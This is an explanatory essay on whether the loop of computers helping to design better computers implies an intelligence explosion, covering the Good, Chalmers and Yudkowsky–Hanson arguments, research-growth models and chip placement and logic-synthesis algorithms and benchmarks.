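# Self-improvement in the software that helps build computers, and why it has not run away

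## The claim that computers already help to build better computers

Engineers design new computers with programs that run on older computers. The new computers run the same programs faster, and engineers use them to design the next ones. This improvement loop has been running for decades, at least since programmers wrote the first compilers (programs that translate human-written code into instructions a processor can run) and the first circuit-design software. Over the same decades, computing power doubled at fairly regular intervals.

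Some theories of machine intelligence predict that a loop of this kind will lead to runaway growth, in which each improvement makes the next one come faster, so the growth rate rises and the doubling time shrinks. Steady exponential growth does not qualify. A processor speed that doubles every two years for half a century is growing at a constant rate. Chip design software, compilers and simulators have long contributed to their own improvement without runaway growth, and people on opposite sides of the debate about self-improving machines cite them as evidence.

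The two sides agree that nobody could design a modern processor without using processors. A current chip contains billions of transistors, the tiny switches that make up its circuits. Each one needs a position and connections, and signals have to reach it on time. One person could once work all of this out, but chips became too complex for that decades ago. Design work now takes a great deal of computing, and in 2013 it occupied most of Intel's servers, according to AIwire's *Inside Intel’s 610K Core EDA System* (2013).

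### Once round the loop

Architects begin a chip by specifying what it must do, how fast, and on how much power. They compare possible designs using simulators, programs that imitate the planned chip on an existing computer. At this early stage, designers at Intel used to wait six weeks to learn whether they had found good spots for a chip's sensors, until the company's engineers wrote a tool that gives the answer in minutes.

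Electronic design automation (EDA) software turns a description of a chip's behaviour into a layout that a factory can manufacture, and checks it. Engineers write the description as text, in a language that looks like a programming language but describes circuits. Logic synthesis then converts the text into a network of small standard circuits called gates, placement gives each gate a position on the chip, and routing draws the wires between them. Many of these problems have more possible answers than any computer could try, so the programs rely on heuristics, which usually find a good answer quickly but do not guarantee the best one.

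Engineers check a chip's design as they develop it. They run test programs on the circuit description in a simulator and compare the results with the specification. Tests can only cover some of the inputs, so engineers also use SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. To check whether a simplified circuit still behaves like the original, a tool writes the statement "these two circuits differ on some input" as a formula. If the solver finds that no setting of the variables makes the formula true, the circuits agree on every input. For the last rounds of testing, companies buy emulators, large and expensive machines that imitate the new chip in hardware and run much faster than a simulator.

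Tape-out is the point at which a chip's finished layout is sent for manufacture. Mistakes are slow and expensive to fix after that, so companies spend a lot on checking the design first.

The factory prints the layout onto silicon with light, using patterned plates called masks. The features are so small that the light blurs them, so software computes a distorted mask pattern whose blurred image is close to the intended shape. One exposure covers a field of about 26 by 33 millimetres. Large processors and AI chips now need more silicon than that, as Silicon Chip's *The History of Intel, Part 3* (2026) recounts, and manufacturers build them from several smaller pieces. The silicon wafers then pass through hundreds of process steps, usually over months. Software schedules and monitors the machines, but it can do little to speed up the chemistry.

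Finally, the chips go into new computers, some of which go to the companies that design chips. People write the code for EDA programs, and a compiler has to translate it for the new processor. Programs also spend much of their time in kernels, which are small, heavily used routines, such as matrix multiplication, that programmers tune for a particular chip. A better compiler or kernel can speed up the design tools even before new hardware arrives.

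So each link of the loop exists. The strength of the loop, meaning how much one round's improvement speeds up the next, can still be low. An engineer who gets a simulation back in half the time still has to think about the result, and the wafers still spend months in the factory.

### Good's argument and the objection from chips

The best-known argument that a loop like this could run away comes from the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. His argument needs two premises:

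1. An ultraintelligent machine would be better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. The design of machines is an intellectual activity.

Such a machine could therefore design better machines than people can. Good expected each machine to design a better one in turn, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Here, the term refers to the hypothesis that machines able to design better machines would set off runaway growth in machine ability.

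The argument that better machines will lead to an explosion needs a further assumption. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, called it the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He also described how it could fail. A machine that is 10 percent more intelligent might design a successor only 5 percent more intelligent than itself, which in turn might manage only 2.5 percent, and so on. Each machine would be better than the last, as Good's premises require, but intelligence would never rise more than about 21 percent above its starting level.

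Chalmers distinguished the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which bears more directly on chips. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out the latter idea in 1985. Suppose that processor speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are programs of human ability running on those processors. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. These periods add up to four years, so speed would pass every finite level within that time. Chalmers added that physical limits would stop the process, though possibly far above present speeds.

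The calculation works only if every step in getting from one processor to the next speeds up along with the processors. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord states explicitly that growth cannot reach infinity at a fixed date unless the time taken by each cycle of the feedback loop falls rapidly towards zero. For chips, each cycle still takes years.

Critics of Good's conclusion point out that computers already help design computers. In 2010 the software engineer and novelist Ramez Naam used Intel as an example, in a passage that Vinding quotes in *When Machines Improve Machines*. Intel designs its processors with giant teams of people and computers. Faster chips allow those computers to run more sophisticated simulations and design software to take over more of the work from the hundreds of engineers on each chip. Naam regarded the people and machines of such a company as together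 forming a superhuman intelligence that improves itself. Yet Intel did not spiral upwards, and its percentage growth slowed as it became larger, as did Google's. Naam concluded that positive feedback is powerful but tends to meet negative feedback that slows it down.

Slowing company growth is weak evidence for Naam's point, because a company's revenue and number of employees depend on the size of its market, and it can run out of new customers while its chips go on improving at the same rate. The steady pace of chip improvement is better evidence. Naam also gave a more technical reason in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a later exchange with the journalist George Dvorsky. He argued that most interesting algorithmic problems take a great deal of computing, and that for some of them exponentially more computing power yields roughly linear progress. He had in mind NP-hard problems,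 which are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and for which nobody knows an algorithm that solves all cases quickly. Several of the main problems in chip layout are NP-hard.

In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, Steve Newman observes that chip design relies on software that needs a lot of computing, and that better chips run this software more efficiently, yet no uncontrolled improvement has followed. He attributes the limit on chips to the manufacturing process, and gives an invented example of a feedback loop that does not accelerate. A company that spends $10 million a year making widgets spends $5 million on research that makes production 3 percent more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the research takes more than 16 years to pay for itself. The research does raise profits, which can fund more research, but the savings from each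 round are too small to fund a larger one.

A common measure of returns to research is r, the number of times performance doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Newman argues against an explosion because he expects improvements to get harder to find as a technology matures. He does not claim to have shown that AI will behave like widgets or chips, and he allows that AI could be the first feedback process on Earth to escape its limits.

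### The same facts as evidence of an explosion

In *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, Tim Tyler begins with the same observation about processors but reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion. He argues that Good was wrong to start from an ultraintelligent machine, because an explosion needs only an intelligent system that can modify its own algorithm, and people together with their machines already form one. His examples come largely from programming. When he began, he wrote machine code for a computer with 32 kilobytes of memory and spent much of his time fitting programs into it. Compilers and other tools later took over that work, and programs now also reorganise code, find errors and run tests.

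Tyler expects human involvement to decline gradually, with programs writing more of the code and people reviewing it less and less often, so he sees no reason for a sudden acceleration when the last reviewer stops. Others who think the explosion has already begun argue that computers do so much of the work of designing a chip that removing people could bring only limited additional gains.

That inference depends on whether one measures the work by operations or by elapsed time. Computers do nearly all of the arithmetic. But suppose that a design takes two years and that the engineers' thinking, meetings and rewriting fill most of that time. Machines that took over the engineers' part could then greatly shorten the cycle, even though people had been doing almost none of the calculation.

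Tyler and Naam disagree less than their conclusions suggest, and mostly over the word "explosion". Both hold that people and machines already improve machines together, and neither expects an abrupt break. Tyler applies the word to a process he traces back through hundreds of millions of years of brain evolution, and computing is obviously part of an explosion in that sense. But used that way, the word no longer implies the sharp change that Good predicted once machines take over the designing. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, likewise warned against confusing an intelligence explosion with a general speedup of the economy or of technology. He had answered Tyler directly in an earlier post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, by asking how much Intel would slow down if its engineers had only computers from 1998.

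One reply in the discussion of that post conceded that Intel's chips have only minor direct effects on productivity inside Intel, but pointed to their effects worldwide. Vinding makes the related point that even a very large technology company is a small part of the world economy and depends entirely on the rest of it. This affects what to count as part of the loop. A narrow loop runs from Intel's processors to the computers on which Intel designs the next ones. A wider loop also includes the suppliers who use those processors to build better factory equipment, and the customers whose spending pays for new factories. The wider loop may well be stronger, but it contains many more people and physical processes that a faster chip does not speed up.

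None of this refutes Good's argument as he stated it, because no machine in the chip industry meets his definition of an ultraintelligent machine. A placement program is far better than any person at finding positions for millions of gates, but it cannot decide what sort of chip a company should make. The record is evidence against the broader claim that using machines to design better machines is enough by itself to produce runaway growth.

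Chalmers restated the argument to cover any capacity, not only intelligence, provided that increases in that capacity bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to create systems with more of it. He also noted that the process could, in principle, begin in a system far below human ability. Computing speed is an obvious candidate for such a capacity, which makes the chip record relevant to his argument. Faster computers did help engineers to create faster computers, but the pace of improvement did not keep rising, so the help was evidently less than proportionate.

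### Three meanings of "self-improving"

Much of the dispute comes from a single adjective that covers three different arrangements.

In self-application, a program works on its own code. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so it can compile itself. If they add a rule for producing faster code, the recompiled compiler will run faster too. Compiling it again won't make it any faster, because the same rules applied to the same source code give the same result. For a further gain, somebody has to think of another rule.

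In assisted improvement, people improve a tool with the help of things the tool has helped to make. The programmers who write EDA software work on computers whose processors were designed with earlier versions of that software. Faster computers let them try more ideas in a day, but for most of the history of chip design the ideas came from people.

In a closed loop, a system designs and builds its successor without people, and the successor does the same. This is what Good had in mind. *When AI builds itself*, by the AI company Anthropic, uses "full recursive self-improvement" to mean something close to this, namely systems capable of fully building their own successors. Anthropic treats such systems as still to come.

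Self-improvement loops that run without people do exist within narrow tasks. AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go, learned by playing against itself millions of times, without any records of human games. Within days it could beat the earlier versions that had defeated the best human players, as Scientific American recounts in *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* But AlphaGo Zero got better only at Go, not at designing learning programs, and people had supplied both its learning method and its chips.

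The software used to build today's computers is an example of assisted improvement, and it includes some self-application where a compiler compiles itself. AI systems have begun to take over more of the design work. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who had developed AI for chip design at Google, launched Ricursive Intelligence in 2025 to cut chip design from years to weeks, according to Peddie's *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*. If the company succeeds, designing a chip will take less time than manufacturing it. VKTR (2026) reported that Ricursive raised $300 million in January 2026 for a platform meant to let AI continuously improve the chips it runs on.

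## When a feedback loop speeds up and when it does not

Faster computers help engineers design faster computers, but whether progress accelerates depends on how much of each gain goes into the next round. Yudkowsky explained the difference with a story about a man who cannot save, in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, his 2008 reply to Tyler.

### From a single bond to runaway growth

The man earns $100,000 a year and spends it all. A friend tells him about compound interest, so he buys a ten-year bond for $10,000 that pays $500 a year, and he spends the $500 too. He believes that he is now using the power of recursion, because money he earned has increased what he earns. His total earnings y after t years are

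y = At

where A is his yearly income. The bond has raised A from $100,000 to $100,500, and there it stays. On a graph, y is still a straight line, only very slightly steeper. Yudkowsky puts a compiler that optimises its own code in the same class, since it speeds itself up once and then stops.

Suppose instead that the man has $100,000 in bonds paying 5 percent, and that he spends 80 percent of the interest on more bonds. The size of the holding now determines how fast it grows:

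dy/dt = Ay

Here y is the value of the bonds, dy/dt is the rate at which that value is rising, and A is 0.04, or 4 percent a year. The value grows exponentially, doubling about every 17 years for as long as he keeps reinvesting. This is a true feedback loop, but it is not runaway growth. A man who reinvested only 0.1 percent of his earnings would also have a feedback loop, but its effect would go unnoticed for a long time.

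Yudkowsky's third equation is

dy/dt = e^y

Yudkowsky arrived at the equation dy/dt = e^y by imagining researchers who are themselves programs running on the chips they design. Here y is the amount of research time they have experienced, and e^y is the speed of the chips after that much research. The solution is y = −ln(C − t), where C is a particular date, and the curve becomes vertical as t approaches C. This is Solomonoff's speed explosion written as an equation, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. Yudkowsky did not think a real process could reach infinity. He wanted to show how drastically a growth curve changes when the output of research sets the speed of the researchers.

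### Computers from ten years ahead

Yudkowsky proposed measuring the strength of a feedback loop by adding a one-time input and seeing how the loop responds. Suppose a man who buys exactly $100 of bonds every year unexpectedly receives $10,000. He is $10,000 richer, but his wealth grows no faster. If he instead invests half of any money he finds, the $10,000 permanently raises his income.

Yudkowsky imagined giving Intel's engineers in 2008 computers from 2018, sealed so that they could use the machines but not copy them. He asked how this would affect Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals, which he took to be 18 months. He asked the same question about engineers using computers from 1998. He guessed that the doubling time would be 17 months with the future machines and 19 with the old ones, and he thought that anyone who expected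 1.8 months with the future machines would be far wrong.

He based the guess on his assumption that Intel spent little on computing compared with salaries and factories, so computing was probably not what held its researchers back. He did not work at Intel, and he asked anyone who did to correct him if he was wrong.

A commenter the others called Jed had worked there, including two years in manufacturing process development. He replied that more computing power does speed up progress, and that the effect is not small. A chip's speed depends on its slowest signal paths, which engineers find with physically realistic simulations. Better simulations let them leave less safety margin. Jed estimated that the same designers, using computers from ten years in the future, would complete design cycles hundreds of times faster. He was less sure about the manufacturing process. Much of that work is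 physical experiments, so he conservatively assumed that more computing power would not speed it up at all.

Jed's reply weakens Yudkowsky's reasoning more than his figure of 17 months. Moore's law describes growth in the number of transistors on a chip, and Jed pointed out that the manufacturing process determines how many fit. A company that could redesign a chip hundreds of times on the same process would probably get better chips, and Jed expected some radically different ones, but the transistors would not get smaller. So 17 months could be about right for transistor counts, even though Yudkowsky had badly underestimated how much designers depend on computing. He admitted that he had not known how heavily Intel relied on simulating the physics of its chips.

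The economist Robin Hanson, who was debating self-improving machines with Yudkowsky at the time, objected to the word "recursive". If it means accelerating growth, somebody still has to show that a particular process is recursive. If it means a loop of factors that each help the next one grow, many processes qualify, and Hanson pointed out that some of them do not accelerate.

A small change to the third equation shows that he was right. Suppose that chip speed rises only with the square root of research time, so that making chips twice as fast takes four times as much research. If the researchers run on their own chips, the equation becomes dy/dt = √y, and chip speed rises in a straight line with calendar time. This is faster than if the researchers worked at a constant speed. But even though the feedback is about as direct as it can be, each doubling still takes twice as long as the one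 before.

Yudkowsky agreed that feeding a process back into itself need not cause an explosion. He replied that the important question about Intel was whether much more or much less computing would change its progress tremendously or only fractionally. Hanson answered that he did not know where "fractional" ended and "tremendous" began, except perhaps in a very simple model.

### What a guess of 17 months implies

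A programmer spends 5 percent of her working time looking through existing code. Somebody gives her a tool that makes this instantaneous, and she now works about 5 percent faster. The example comes from the essay *Why AI may not foom*, which uses it to explain why better tools often do little for the people who make tools. Computer architects know the rule behind it as Amdahl's law: speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to the time that part took. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster, the total time falls to

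(1 − p) + p/s

of what it was.

In Yudkowsky's guess, s is 100, because computers that double in speed every 18 months become about 100 times faster in ten years. For the cycle to fall from 18 months to 17, p has to be about 0.056, which means the engineers spend about one month in 18 waiting for computers. The future machines cut that month to a few hours. Infinitely fast machines would save only those few hours more, so the cycle would still take about 17 months.

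The other half of Yudkowsky's guess, that doubling would take 19 months if the machines became 100 times slower, does not fit the same figure. If one month of the cycle goes on computing, that month turns into 101 months on the slower machines. Adding the 17 months of other work gives 118 months, or almost ten years per doubling. The formula gives 19 months only if the engineers wait for computers for about seven hours in a year and a half.

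Intel would try to shorten the delay. Yudkowsky expected the company to link many old computers together, which he thought it could easily afford. Jed doubted that this would work well, because software that runs efficiently on large numbers of processors is hard to write and even harder to change. The engineers could also simulate less. Jed thought that with far less computing power they would have to design very conservatively, staying well clear of possible timing faults, and would release new designs much more slowly. Extra machines and cautious designs might together keep the delay far below 100 months, but Intel would have to spend more money or accept worse chips.

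The lopsided result explains how both sides of the argument about chips can be partly right. A tool can be essential even if improving it barely speeds up the work. Taking the computers away would severely delay the schedule, but making them infinitely fast would shorten it by only a month. Similarly, a chip factory would have to close without very pure water, but a second pipeline would not make it produce chips any faster.

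Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work, but in chip design the work grew. Jed remarked that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex. The engineers had used the extra computing power to handle harder designs instead of finishing sooner. A model of the loop therefore has to include both the growing difficulty of the work and the growing speed of the machines.

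### A model with people, computers and rising difficulty

Economists have a standard way to do this. Charles Jones published a model in 1995 in which research produces new ideas but each idea makes the next one harder to find. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* sets out the equation and its two kinds of diminishing returns. With computers added to the research staff, a version for chips looks like this:

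growth rate of A = (L^(1−a) × C^a)^λ × A^(−β)

A constant that only sets the units is left out. The symbols mean the following:

- A is the performance of chips (no longer the income of the man with the bond).
- L is the number of people doing the research.
- C is the computing power they use. It is proportional to A, because a company that buys the same number of chips each year gets more computing from better chips.
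- a is computing's share of the research effort, between 0 and 1. If a is 0.1, then 10 percent more computing has roughly the effect of 1 percent more of everything.
- λ (lambda) allows for people getting in each other's way. If it is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. It is usually lower, because two teams working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. The higher it is, the more a given effort loses its effect as chips get better.

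Since C is proportional to A, chip performance appears twice in the equation. Higher performance raises the growth rate by helping the researchers, which contributes a factor of A^(aλ), and lowers it because the easy improvements have been used up, which contributes A^(−β). The two factors multiply to A^(aλ − β). With a fixed number of people, the growth rate rises over time only if aλ is greater than β. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, and if aλ is smaller, the growth rate falls.

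This example uses invented values, λ = 0.8 and β = 0.2, to make the arithmetic easy. The first doubling of performance takes 18 months. In the first case, computing's share, a, is 0.1, so aλ is 0.08, well below β. The second doubling then takes 19.6 months, and the eleventh, after chips have become about a thousand times faster, takes 41. Without any improvement in the engineers' machines, the eleventh would have taken 72 months. The loop offsets 40 percent of the growing difficulty, and the rest still slows progress.

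If computing's share is instead 0.5 and everything else is unchanged, aλ is 0.4, twice β. The second doubling then takes 15.7 months, and the eleventh takes four and a half. If the equation held indefinitely, performance would become infinite after 11.6 years. The threshold between the two cases is a share of 0.25.

Performance can still double at regular intervals in the first case if companies keep hiring. With these numbers, they need 12 percent more researchers for each doubling, or a little over three times as many after ten doublings. Hiring is thus one way to get steady exponential growth from a weak loop without aλ and β happening to be equal. Yudkowsky suggested something similar in his exchange with Hanson. He wrote that if computing power was only loosely tied to Intel's research, Moore's law might be regular because of the market, with Intel spending whatever it took to achieve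 a certain improvement and no more.

The threshold can also be written in terms of r, the returns to research, which in this model is λ divided by β, or 4 in both examples. Growth accelerates when a times r is greater than 1. High returns to research are therefore not enough if people do most of the work, because people do not get faster when chips do.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derived an equivalent condition differently. He divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which further progress becomes harder, and calls the result a reproduction number, like the number of people one patient infects in an epidemic. This number is 0.4 in the first example and 2 in the second. In his basic model, hiring more people speeds up progress without changing the number, so an industry can move fast while still below the threshold. A loop that has just crossed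 the threshold can also look ordinary for a while. A graph of falling prices or rising speeds is therefore not enough by itself to tell which side of the threshold an industry is on.

### Weak links and linked loops

A single number for computing's share combines the effects of a chain of steps. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes each step by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent. The strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities. Suppose that chips 1 percent faster make simulations only 0.8 percent faster, because memory does not keep up. Suppose also that simulations 1 percent faster make design work 0.3 percent faster, and that design work 1 percent faster raises the rate of chip improvement by 0.5 percent. The loop's strength is then 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.12. Doubling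 any one of these elasticities would double the loop's strength, and an elasticity near zero at any step makes the whole loop weak even if the others are high.

Elasticities can also fall as the loop runs. The growth equation keeps computing's share constant, so additional computing can always partly replace people. Under Amdahl's law, however, each further speed-up helps less. After one 100-fold speed-up, waiting for computers takes up only a few hours of Yudkowsky's 17-month cycle, so a second 100-fold speed-up saves almost no time. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of bottleneck wherever inputs are strong complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. They roughly estimate that in AI research, where AI systems now write much of the code, the feedback is still below the threshold but has been getting stronger.

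Feedback loops that would each die out alone can keep growing if they feed one another. Suppose an improvement at either of two companies leads to another 0.6 times as large at the same company in the next round, after allowing for the greater difficulty. On its own, each company's gains die away. But if each improvement also leads to one 0.5 times as large at the other company, and both start with a gain of 1, each has a gain of 1.1 in the next round, and the gains keep growing. Burtsev proves the general result for any number of research groups. This supports the commenter who told Yudkowsky to look beyond Intel to the effects of its chips worldwide, although it does not show that those effects are large enough.

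*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds another link to the loop, in which higher output funds more research. In its simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Small amounts of automation outside software can therefore have a large effect, at least in a model that sets no minimum time for each cycle of the loop.

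### How long each round takes

How fast a feedback loop grows depends on how long each round takes as well as how much it grows in each round. The first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, illustrates this. Yudkowsky described it in his 2013 paper but warned that he did not mean it as an argument by analogy. Each split uranium atom led, on average, to 1.0006 more splitting, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons were released late, when fragments of the split atoms decayed. If all the neutrons had been released immediately, with the same growth per round, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

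A chip development cycle takes years, which limits the speed of even a strong loop. In Burtsev's model, adding researchers makes a self-amplifying loop faster only up to a point. With a reproduction number of 2, the effect of an extra improvement can at most double each cycle. If a cycle takes three years, the effect can double at most once every three years, however many people work on it.

The infinite growth in the second example above depends on ignoring this limit. The equation treats progress as continuous, so an improvement speeds up the research as soon as somebody thinks of it, whereas real engineers have to wait for the chip. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* works out what happens when the time for each round shrinks at first but cannot fall below some minimum. If every round multiplies performance by the same factor, growth accelerates until the rounds reach their minimum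 length, then continues exponentially at that faster rate. Suppose that each new chip is twice as fast as the last, and that engineers cut the time per chip from 18 months to six, most of which is spent in the factory. Performance then doubles every six months instead of every 18, and the doubling time stops shrinking. After that, growth could keep accelerating only if each new chip brought a larger multiple than the one before.

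## Chip design software: placement, routing and logic synthesis

EDA programs produce a chip's layout in steps, each starting from the output of the one before.

### From a description to a layout

Logic synthesis turns a text description of what a circuit should compute and store at each clock tick into a netlist, which is a list of gates and the connections between them. The synthesis program also needs a target clock speed and a library of the gates that the factory can make. The first stage, logic optimisation, looks for a smaller or faster network that behaves in the same way. For example, "(a and b) or (a and c)" needs three gates, but the equivalent "a and (b or c)" needs two. Technology mapping then builds the network from gates in the library.

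Floorplanning uses the netlist to set the outline of the chip, the positions of large blocks such as memories, and the points where signals enter and leave. Engineers often do part of this by hand. Placement then gives each remaining gate a position.

Most chips keep their parts in step with a clock signal, which has to reach all the storage elements at nearly the same moment. After the gates are placed, clock tree synthesis adds a branching network of wires and amplifiers to deliver the signal. Timing analysis uses the gates' positions and the estimated wire lengths to calculate how long a signal takes to travel along each path. With a 1 GHz clock, a signal has one nanosecond between ticks. If a path takes 1.05 nanoseconds, the software has to substitute stronger gates, add amplifiers or move the gates closer together.

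Routing takes the placed gates and the factory's rules on wire width and spacing, and produces the exact shape of every wire in a stack of metal layers.

In practice, the steps depend on one another in both directions. Delays depend on wire lengths, which nobody knows exactly until the router has finished. The placement program has to choose much earlier which gates to keep close together, so it uses estimates and leaves safety margins, which make the chip slower and larger. Engineers also can't be sure that a placement leaves enough room for the wires until a router has fitted them in. Andrew Kahng, a chip layout researcher at the University of California, San Diego, describes several of these circular dependencies. His paper *Advancing Placement* (2021) also reports anecdotal evidence that moving one step from one good layout system to another makes the results worse. A better algorithm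 for a single step may therefore improve the finished chip very little until engineers have adapted the other steps to it.

### How programs place millions of gates

A placement program tries to keep the total length of wire short, because long wires slow signals down and waste power. A net is a set of gates that one wire must connect. The usual estimate of its length is the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle that contains all of them. As Lin, Pan and colleagues (2020) write in *DREAMPlace 2.0*, the problem is to

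minimise WL(x, y), subject to Dᵢ(x, y) ≤ t for every bin i

Here x and y are the positions of the gates, and WL is the total estimated wire length. The program divides the chip into a grid of bins. Dᵢ measures how full bin i is, and t is the maximum allowed for any bin. Without this limit the gates would overlap, because that makes the wires shortest.

*Optimality and Scalability Study of Existing Placement Algorithms* (Chang, Cong and Xie, 2003) gives a small example with nine gates on a three-by-three grid. Six nets connect two gates each, two connect three and two connect four. The shortest possible total wire length is 14 grid units. There are 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 ways to arrange the gates, and a program that checks a million arrangements a second would check them all in less than half a second. With 16 gates on a four-by-four grid, the same program would need eight months, and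 with 25 gates about 490 billion years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only 18 gates in eight months instead of 16.

Real chips have millions of gates, and placement is NP-hard, so placement programs rely on heuristics. Making only swaps that improve the layout works poorly, because the search soon reaches an arrangement that no single swap can improve, even though much better ones exist.

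Simulated annealing gets out of such traps by sometimes accepting a change for the worse. The program swaps two gates at random and keeps the swap if the wires get shorter. If they get longer by d, it keeps the swap with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that the program gradually lowers. A swap that adds two units of wire has a 37 percent chance of being kept when T is 2, but less than a 2 percent chance when T is 0.5. The search therefore explores widely at first and makes fewer harmful swaps later. The method gives good results on small circuits but needs an enormous number of swaps on large ones. Researchers still work on trial-and-error searches like this, and *BBOPlace-Bench* (2025) describes recent versions as potentially among the best placement methods.

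Recursive partitioning is quicker. The program splits the netlist into two roughly equal parts, with as few nets as possible crossing between them, and assigns each part to one half of the chip. It then splits each half in the same way until the pieces are small. Brian Kernighan and Shen Lin published an effective way of finding such splits in 1970. Their program swaps pairs of gates between the two parts and locks each pair in place after its swap. It keeps swapping even when the number of crossing nets temporarily rises, then returns to the best split it found. In 1982 Charles Fiduccia and Robert Mattheyses published a version that moves one gate at a time and keeps better records of which moves would help. This made the time for a pass over the circuit proportional to the circuit's size, rather than to its square or cube.

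Merging closely connected gates into clusters before splitting the circuit brought a further improvement. Madden's *What's So Hard About (Mixed-Size) Placement?* shows why, using an IBM circuit with 12,752 gates and blocks and 14,111 nets. A random split of this circuit cuts about 9,200 nets on average. After ten rounds of merging have reduced it to 1,019 clusters, a random split cuts only about 2,850, because most of the bad splits are no longer possible. On a set of 18 IBM circuits, a typical run of the 1982 method cut 2.3 times as many nets as a typical run of hMetis, a program that uses clustering, and this gain did not require a faster computer.

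Partitioning has a weakness of its own, since an early split limits everything that follows. Analytic placement avoids this by moving all the gates at once. It treats their positions as continuous quantities and replaces the wire length with a smooth formula, so that the program can calculate which way to move each gate to shorten the wires. In one widely used version the gates behave like electric charges that repel one another. The program minimises

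WL(x, y) + w × D(x, y)

where D is a penalty for crowding. The weight w starts small, so the gates first gather near the ones they connect to, and then rises until they have spread out. This stage, global placement, leaves small overlaps. A second program, the legaliser, moves each gate to a permitted site, and detailed placement then makes small swaps and shifts to shorten the wires further.

In a 2005 contest on circuits with large fixed blocks, the analytic program APlace far outperformed Madden's partitioning program. The partitioning program treated the blocks as obstacles and made poor use of the space between them, while APlace could shift gates through the gaps. The two programs' results were closer on circuits with movable blocks.

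### Placement puzzles with known answers

Contests rank programs against one another but do not show how much better a layout could be. Chang, Cong and Xie solved this problem by building test circuits from layouts known to be optimal. Their benchmarks, called PEKO, start with equal-sized gates packed in a grid. A program then adds nets one at a time, each connecting neighbouring gates within the smallest rectangle that can hold that many gates. Since no net could be shorter, no other arrangement can have a smaller total net length. The researchers then gave placement programs the netlist without the gate positions.

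They tested four programs on 18 such circuits with about 12,500 to 210,000 gates, matching the numbers of gates and nets in real IBM circuits. mPL, a university program, produced layouts with wires 1.46 times the best possible length on average, compared with 1.84 times for QPlace, a commercial product from Cadence. Dragon and Capo, two other university programs, averaged 2.09 and 2.38 times. On circuits ten times larger, QPlace's ratio rose only to 1.88, while mPL's rose to 1.71 and mPL ran out of memory on half of the circuits. Dragon, which refines its layouts by simulated annealing, finished only six of the 18 within a 24-hour limit.

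Those results revived interest in placement, and by 2007 newer programs had reduced the excess on these puzzles to about 12 to 40 percent (Cong, Romesis and colleagues, 2007, *Locality and Utilization in Placement Suboptimality*). Much of the improvement seems to have been real rather than a result of tuning the software to the puzzles, because mPL also came to produce 24 percent shorter wires on IBM test circuits (Cong and Minkovich, 2007, *Optimality Study of Logic Synthesis for LUT-Based FPGAs*).

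In PEKO circuits, unlike real ones, every net connects neighbours and all the gates are the same size. Cong, Romesis and colleagues therefore built two more sets. In one, more than half of the nets spanned longer distances, and three leading programs came within 7 percent of the best wire length on every circuit. The other set included large blocks and empty space, and its reference layouts were at most 8 percent longer than the best possible. Nine programs did much worse on this set, with average wire lengths from 1.2 times the reference for APlace to 3.5 times for Dragon.

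Plots of the gates' final positions showed that whole groups of gates had drifted in the same direction from their best positions. Moving one gate or a few neighbours back often does not help, because they then sit further from the rest of the group. The program has to shift large groups together by small amounts, so running the usual local refinement for longer, or on a faster computer, would not have removed these errors.

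Nobody has a comparable figure for real chips, since nobody knows their best possible layouts. Kahng argued in 2021 that researchers understood the remaining gap about as poorly as they had more than 20 years earlier. Progress has slowed on standard contest circuits, where researchers can compare layouts with the best known ones. RePlAce, an analytic program from 2018, shortened the wires by an average of 2 percent compared with the best earlier results.

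Even comparisons between programs can be unreliable. *Benchmarker* (Rana, Bacchav and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ChiPFormer, a machine-learning placement method. A 2023 paper reported its wire length on a test circuit as 1.67, and a 2025 paper reported 3.35. The confirmed figure for RePlAce, another placement program, is about 2.15, so ChiPFormer is either clearly better or much worse, depending on which figure is used. Shorter wires also do not guarantee a better chip. *Benchmarking End-to-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (Wang et al., 2025) ran six AI-based programs on 20 circuits, took the layouts through the later design steps, and found the final speed, power and area unsatisfactory.

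### Why logic synthesis looks so much worse

Cong and Minkovich wanted a similar test for logic synthesis. They used FPGAs, chips whose logic customers can program after manufacture. The FPGAs in the study are built from small lookup tables that can each compute any function of four inputs, so a good synthesis program uses as few tables as possible.

The researchers designed a small circuit with five inputs and five outputs, and used an exact solver to prove that technology mapping needed at least seven tables to implement it. They then connected many copies in layers so that mapping could not save tables by combining parts of different copies. One of these circuits has ten copies in two layers, so its best mapping uses 70 tables. They called these circuits LEKO, for "logic synthesis examples with known optimal". Four leading programs, two commercial and two from universities, used on average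 15 percent more tables than necessary.

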